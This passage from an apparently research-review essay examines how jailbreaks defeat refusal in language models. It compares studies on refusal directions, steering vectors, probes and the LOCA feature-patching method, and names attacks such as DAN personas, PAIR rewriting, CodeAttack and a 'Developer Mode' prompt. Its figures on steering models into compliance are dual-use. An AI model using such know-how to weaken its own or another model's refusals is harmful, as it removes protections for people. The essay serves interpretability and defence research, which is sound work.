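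To see at which layer the model settles on a letter, the researchers trained a small translator for each layer to turn its intermediate state into a prediction of the next token. In Llama, the correct letter's probability rose sharply in layers 15 to 18, while the refusing token's probability stayed near zero. On open-ended questions, the refusing token's probability rose gradually from about layer 11.

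The researchers then ranked Llama's attention heads by how much they directly raised the scores of the four letters and removed the top ten. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusing token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

In this case the arithmetic fits the continuation theory's prediction. The odds of the refusing token against the correct letter rose about eightfold, which is what would happen if removing the heads lowered the letter's score by 2.1 and left the refusing token's score unchanged. That is plausible, because the researchers chose the heads for raising the letters' scores. Refusal could therefore gain because the letter's score fell, without any recovery of the refusal signal. But the gain is small, and the model would still have answered with a letter. In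 Qwen3-8B, removing the corresponding heads didn't bring refusal back. According to the paper's limitations section, refusal didn't return in Llama either when a system message demanded the letter.

Competition from the letter heads can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal signal was low before they acted. At layer 11 of Llama, questions the model usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The heads the researchers removed are mostly in layers 24 to 31, and a later layer can't change an earlier one while the model reads the prompt. The continuation theory predicts that the refusal signal stays near its plain-request level, but it fell by about two thirds, which fits the suppression theory. Restoring the signal at layer 11 while keeping the demand for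 a letter would show which effect matters more.

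## Whether different jailbreaks and models share one mechanism

The experiments on suffixes, roleplay and forced openings support different theories, but they also used different models and measurements. If every jailbreak changed a model in the same way, researchers could study one attack and apply the findings to the others. Several studies have compared attacks within the same models, and their results seem to conflict at first.

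### Undoing one attack with another attack's vector

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, started with 25 types of jailbreak and four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they recorded the model's state at the end of the prompt, in a middle layer, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference:

v = mean( x with the jailbreak − x without it )

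They scaled these vectors to the same length and subtracted them, one at a time, from the model's states while it processed jailbreaks that had succeeded before. On average, 0–14% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random vector. A vector computed from optimised suffixes stopped every test jailbreak in the three models for which they computed one, even though the other jailbreaks were readable text. Adding the vectors to the model's states while it processed plain harmful requests made 27–93% of the requests succeed, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

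Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. They also cite the cosine similarities between the vectors, which are mostly 0.4 to 0.6. These similarities are weak evidence because the vectors share a starting point, as do most of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions.

The transfer between attacks is better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. Subtracting any of the vectors pushes the model's state back toward its state on plain harmful requests, which it refuses. A strong enough push in that direction can restore refusal regardless of how the attack worked. The transfer test also covers only jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the same push makes the model refuse harmless requests.

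They then looked for the shared component by measuring a harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt. The signal fell under most attacks, but the size of the drop didn't match how well the attacks worked. In Qwen1.5 14B, one persona attack succeeded on 97% of requests but lowered the signal relatively little. In MPT 7B, the drops were generally small. The signal may also be misnamed, because they measured it at a template token after the request, where Zhao and colleagues later found that states reflect refusal more than harm.

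### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests (the total presumably includes the 300 plain requests). In five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on the model's state at the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time in three of the models.

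To test whether the probes had found something common to all attacks, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the tenth averaged below 70% in most models and was often worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but accept that there might be a universal feature their probes can't detect.

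Both results could come from the same model. Suppose its state has three numbers, the model refuses when the first is above 5, and the other two reflect only the style of the prompt.

| Prompt | State | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (10, 0, 0) | Refuses |
| Successful attack A | (2, 6, 0) | Complies |
| Successful attack B | (2, 0, 6) | Complies |

The vectors for the two attacks are (−8, 6, 0) and (−8, 0, 6). Subtracting A's vector from B's state gives (10, −6, 6), so the model refuses. This is the transfer that Ball and colleagues found.

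Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 10% of the time. If the first number is noisy, a probe may do best by reading the second, which only shows whether attack A was used. Its predictions would then be right 90% of the time on these two attacks. On a new attack that leaves the second number at zero and succeeds 80% of the time, the same probe would always predict failure and be right only 20% of the time.

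A probe could score well on Kirch and colleagues' data just by recognising the jailbreak method, because success rates varied widely between methods. In Ministral-8B, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A better test would be to train the probe on successes and failures of a single method, so that recognising the method doesn't help, and then measure its AUC on another method.

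Another of their experiments suggests that the attacks do have something in common. They used probes trained on all the attack types to decide how to change the models' internal states, then tested the changes on 100 harmful requests that contained no attack. Changes guided by a small nonlinear probe made the models comply more often, and reversing them made the models comply less often, with little effect on a test of general knowledge. These results would be hard to explain if the probe had learned only to identify attack styles. However, they compared these changes with those guided by other probes and with fine-tuning, not with random changes of the same size.

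### Three attacks with three patterns of signals

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harm and refusal separately and found different patterns. They computed harmfulness and refusal directions with Zhao and colleagues' method, then examined successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are close to perpendicular.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
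|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| Request hidden in a coding task (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

The persona pattern is what the disconnection theory predicts, and Chowdhury and colleagues found something similar for roleplay. The coding pattern looks more like mismatched generalisation, where the model doesn't detect the harm. Rewriting is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Chua and colleagues say that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing these directions before any refusal signal can appear, but their own result for rewriting doesn't fit this explanation. Either something outweighed the refusal signal, as the continuation theory predicts, or the direction at that layer doesn't control refusal in such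 prompts.

The patterns come from projections onto directions computed from harmful and harmless requests, which were drawn from different collections. A coding prompt may resemble the harmless collection because of its form, whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. The measurements during the answer are even less reliable. For each kind of prompt, Chua and colleagues chose the token where the signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. They also defined the answer's refusal direction by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so it's odd that harmful answers scored high on it.

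Their defence gives a partial test. They fine-tuned the model to activate both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, and also trained it to write refusals. For comparison, they did ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
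| Rewriting by a second model | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |

The training barely weakened the coding attack. Chua and colleagues say this is because the attack activates neither direction, so the training has nothing to amplify. But ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use the directions, also failed against it, so the coding prompts may have been too unlike the training examples. The result shows that this attack differs from the others in some way that matters for defence, but not that the difference lies in these two directions.

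Ball and colleagues show that a single change to a model's activations can counter many attacks, while Kirch and colleagues show that a predictor of success trained on some attacks fails on others. Chua and colleagues find that attacks leave different combinations of signals. These findings conflict less than the studies' conclusions do, because attacks could start in different ways and still converge on the same later change, such as a weaker refusal signal. To test this, an experimenter could take each attack, restore only the refusal component to the level it has when the same request is made without a jailbreak, and see which attacks fail.

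### Finding the changes that reverse one jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one explanation covers every jailbreak, so they look for a separate explanation of each one. Their method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse a particular jailbreak. It works at one layer and uses the directions of a sparse autoencoder. The procedure is:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping the plain request's tokens to make the lengths equal. The template tokens match one to one.
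2. For every token and every feature direction v in the jailbreak, estimate how much the first-token prediction would move toward the plain request's prediction if the state had the plain request's projection on v.
3. Make the single change with the best estimate, leaving the rest of the state alone.
4. Run the model again with that change in place, recompute all the estimates, and repeat.

The estimate in the second step multiplies a gradient by the size of the change:

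d = (∇KL · v) × ((x plain − x jailbreak) · v)

A negative d means the change should bring the two predictions closer. Across 28,000 changes in Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

Ranking the features again after each change matters when their effects overlap. Suppose changing feature A would reduce the difference between the predictions by 3, B by 2.8 and C by 1.5, but A and B overlap so much that changing B after A would barely reduce it further. A method that picks the top two at the start would choose A and B, while LOCA would choose A and C.

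Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection, allowing up to 20 changes.

| Model | Layer where it generally restored refusal | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 onwards | 9 |

Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. Both average the gradient over all tokens and choose every change at once, which LOCA does not. When Kumar and Ahuja removed these two improvements from LOCA in Gemma-2-2B, it also did worse, which supports their account of why it works. The comparison with the earlier methods favours LOCA somewhat, because Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt those methods to this task and LOCA directly optimises one of the scores they used. "Refusal" here means only that the first token matched.

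In one of Kumar and Ahuja's checks, matching the request's tokens at random worked, surprisingly, about as well as matching them in order. They suggest that most tokens of a harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can supply the replacement values. Alternatively, removing the jailbreak's value may matter more than restoring anything specific to the harmful request. They could distinguish these explanations by taking the replacement values from a harmless request, the control that undid Kwon's full recovery. They also don't compare LOCA's chosen features with random ones.

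### What the changes explain

Their case study uses a prompt that told Llama to operate in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. They applied LOCA separately at two layers. In the table, KL measures how much the first-token prediction still differs from the one for the plain request.

| Layer | Change | Where the feature is usually active | KL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
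| 11 | Raise | After harmful chat requests | 0.77 |
| 11 | Lower | After requests for code | 0.04 (refuses) |
| 3 | Lower | Generic text, with no clear pattern | 4.03 |
| 3 | Lower | Text about newsletters, cookies and logging in | 2.71 |
| 3 | Lower | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.99 |
| 3 | Lower | The same feature, at another full stop | 0.77 |
| 3 | Raise | After generally harmless questions | 0.40 (refuses) |

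The layer 11 result is easy to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja say that the jailbreak suppressed a feature for harmful requests and made the prompt resemble a harmless request for code. The layer 3 result is much less clear. The first change falls on a token from the word "fabricating", which they take as evidence that the model believes fabricating information is harmless. But they infer this from the word, not from the feature, which has no clear meaning.

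The last change is the most puzzling, because raising a feature associated with harmless questions made the model refuse. Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted the feature. Alternatively, the label may be right but irrelevant, because LOCA changes the state's projection on the feature's direction, and other features can overlap with that direction. If a refusal-related direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it, a change of 0.70 along the first also adds 0.21 along the second. Knowing where a feature is active therefore may not be enough to predict the effect of such a change.

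The last change also didn't produce the refusal by itself. The first four had already reduced the KL divergence to 0.77, and the fifth then made a refusing token the top prediction. Removing each change in turn would show which ones are necessary for the refusal and test whether the set is minimal. It may not be, because LOCA picks the best single change at each step, and later changes may make an early one unnecessary.

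Restoring a set of feature values can be enough to bring back the start of a refusal even if the jailbreak didn't work by changing them. The search considers every feature at every token, or tens of millions of possible changes in the case study, and some could push the model toward refusal through a mechanism the attack didn't affect. Setting the same features to their values under attack while the model processes the plain request would be a stronger test.

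Experiments could also test whether the changes at layer 3 cause those at layer 11. If they do, making the layer 3 changes should raise the harmful-request feature and lower the code feature at layer 11. If the layer 3 changes restore refusal without these effects, the jailbreak can be reversed in at least two separate ways, and neither explains it alone.

LOCA could also help test whether different attacks share a mechanism. Kumar and Ahuja report that the changes LOCA makes in Llama are mostly on the request's tokens in early layers and shift toward template tokens in the middle layers. They don't report how often the same features recur. Finding the same few features across personas, suffixes and ciphers would be much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than finding similar vectors.

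### How training changes refusal

Jailbreaks might also work differently in different models because the models refuse differently. To test this, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods on each. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate safe answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added a written chain of reasoning before each safety decision. ORPO used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

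In all three models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. The important components also differed. The table summarises Nguyen and colleagues' patching results.

| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head, which works against refusal | One late MLP, which promotes refusal | Effects spread over several MLPs |
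| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects across components | Uneven effects, mostly in MLPs | Similar effects across components |
| Qwen3-8B | Mostly MLPs | Mostly MLPs | Mostly MLPs |

Both the training method and the base model seem to matter, but the comparison is less controlled than its description suggests. ORPO needs rejected answers, so its models trained on 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the others trained on 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 general instructions. This difference can't explain why supervised and reasoning-augmented training, which used the same data, had different results. The timing of the measurement might explain it. A reasoning model has yet to write its reasoning when the prompt ends, so a measurement taken there would be too early to capture its decision to refuse.

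The findings may also vary between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues used one fixed seed, and two runs of the same Gemma model disagreed on whether to refuse 18 of 256 harmless prompts. When they resampled the prompts, the ranking of components changed considerably for Gemma's supervised and ORPO versions (rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39). This would be expected if many components have similar effects, but it means a list of the top few components has little significance in those models.

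They also link circuits to attacks, saying that supervised versions of Llama and Gemma are vulnerable to personas and similar attacks because attention heads are sensitive to wording, while Qwen relies on MLPs and is more vulnerable to encoding. With only nine trained models, this is a correlation with many possible causes. Part of the difference existed before any of this training, when attacks and direct requests together succeeded on 33% of prompts in Qwen, 66% in Llama and 72% in Gemma. An experimenter could test the link by changing the relevant heads or MLPs and checking whether the model became more vulnerable to one kind of attack and not the other.

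The same steering can also have different side effects in different models. Adding the refusal direction at a strength of 10 lowered all three Llama versions' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 29–36% to 0–4%, while Gemma's scores stayed about the same throughout. A strength that affects only refusal in one model may therefore impair other abilities in another.

### Moving a refusal direction to a different architecture

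All the models discussed so far are transformers. A state-space model replaces attention with a running summary of the text, which it updates at each token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether such a model has the same refusal direction as a transformer. They compared two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with the state-space model Falcon-Mamba-7B. They also tested RWKV-6, which uses another form of recurrence, and Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with state-space layers.

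Two models' internal states are not directly comparable, so the experimenters ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's states to the other's. They used this map to translate the first model's refusal direction, then removed the translated direction from the second model's states. Attacks became about as successful as when they removed the second model's own refusal direction, while removing a translated random direction had far less effect. The result was clear between the transformer and the state-space model, but weaker in RWKV-6 and in the attention layers of Zamba2.

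A flexible map could create this match by learning where the second model keeps its own refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore repeated the fit with a rotation, which can turn the space but can't stretch it:

minimise Σ ‖R xᵢ − yᵢ‖², where RᵀR = I

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' states for prompt i. A harm probe translated by the rotation separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. On a difficult category of prompts left out of the fit, its AUC was 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the second model's own probe. Fitting the rotation to mismatched prompts lowered the score to 0.33.

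A rotation between two models' representations cannot create a direction, but it can turn any one direction into any other. If harmful and harmless prompts differ from left to right in one model and from bottom to top in the other, a quarter turn lines up those differences, whatever else the models represent. Because the rotation was fitted on both kinds of prompt, aligning this difference is an easy way to reduce the error. A stricter test would fit the rotation on harmless prompts alone and then use it to translate the refusal direction. If the translated direction still controlled refusal, the two models would have more in common than a separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

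Bosco and Srinivasan also found that they had to compute the direction from what a layer newly writes, because directions computed from the running total (the residual stream) led to degenerate text. In transformers, this seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' work, which found directions that control refusal in the residual stream of 13 models. The difference may come from how each team chose layers and strengths.

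Jailbreaks could work differently in transformers and Falcon-Mamba even if the models fully shared a refusal direction. In transformers, successful suffixes appear to draw attention away from the request. Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads, yet 15 of 100 prompts with optimised suffixes succeeded when it had no extra defence. Unless the model would have answered those requests anyway, the suffixes must have worked through its running summary.

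### From small open models to closed ones

Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction is the broadest result, having worked in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Findings about particular components generalize less easily. Yin, Han and Li had to change several times as many attention heads in Llama-3-70B as in the smaller Llama models. Nguyen and colleagues note that studies of whether circuits stay consistent across model sizes have mixed results and have only covered models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters.

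Chua and colleagues provide some evidence that findings from smaller models carry over to 70 billion parameters. The layers where harm and refusal separate best fall at similar relative depths in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, and their defence worked on both. But the coding attack succeeded 69% of the time on the original 70B model, about twice as often as on the smaller one. At 70B, they tested the defence but not whether the three attacks produce the same patterns of signals. Most of the detailed interventions, including Kwon's, were done on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

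For closed models, only the developer can normally run such experiments. Anthropic's 2025 traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku are the main example. Haiku went back to refusing partway through its answer, which Kwon's small models rarely did. But the two attacks were different, so size may have little to do with the contrast. To find out, Anthropic or another developer would need to run the same attack on small and large models from one family, restore the same signals in each, and publish the controls.
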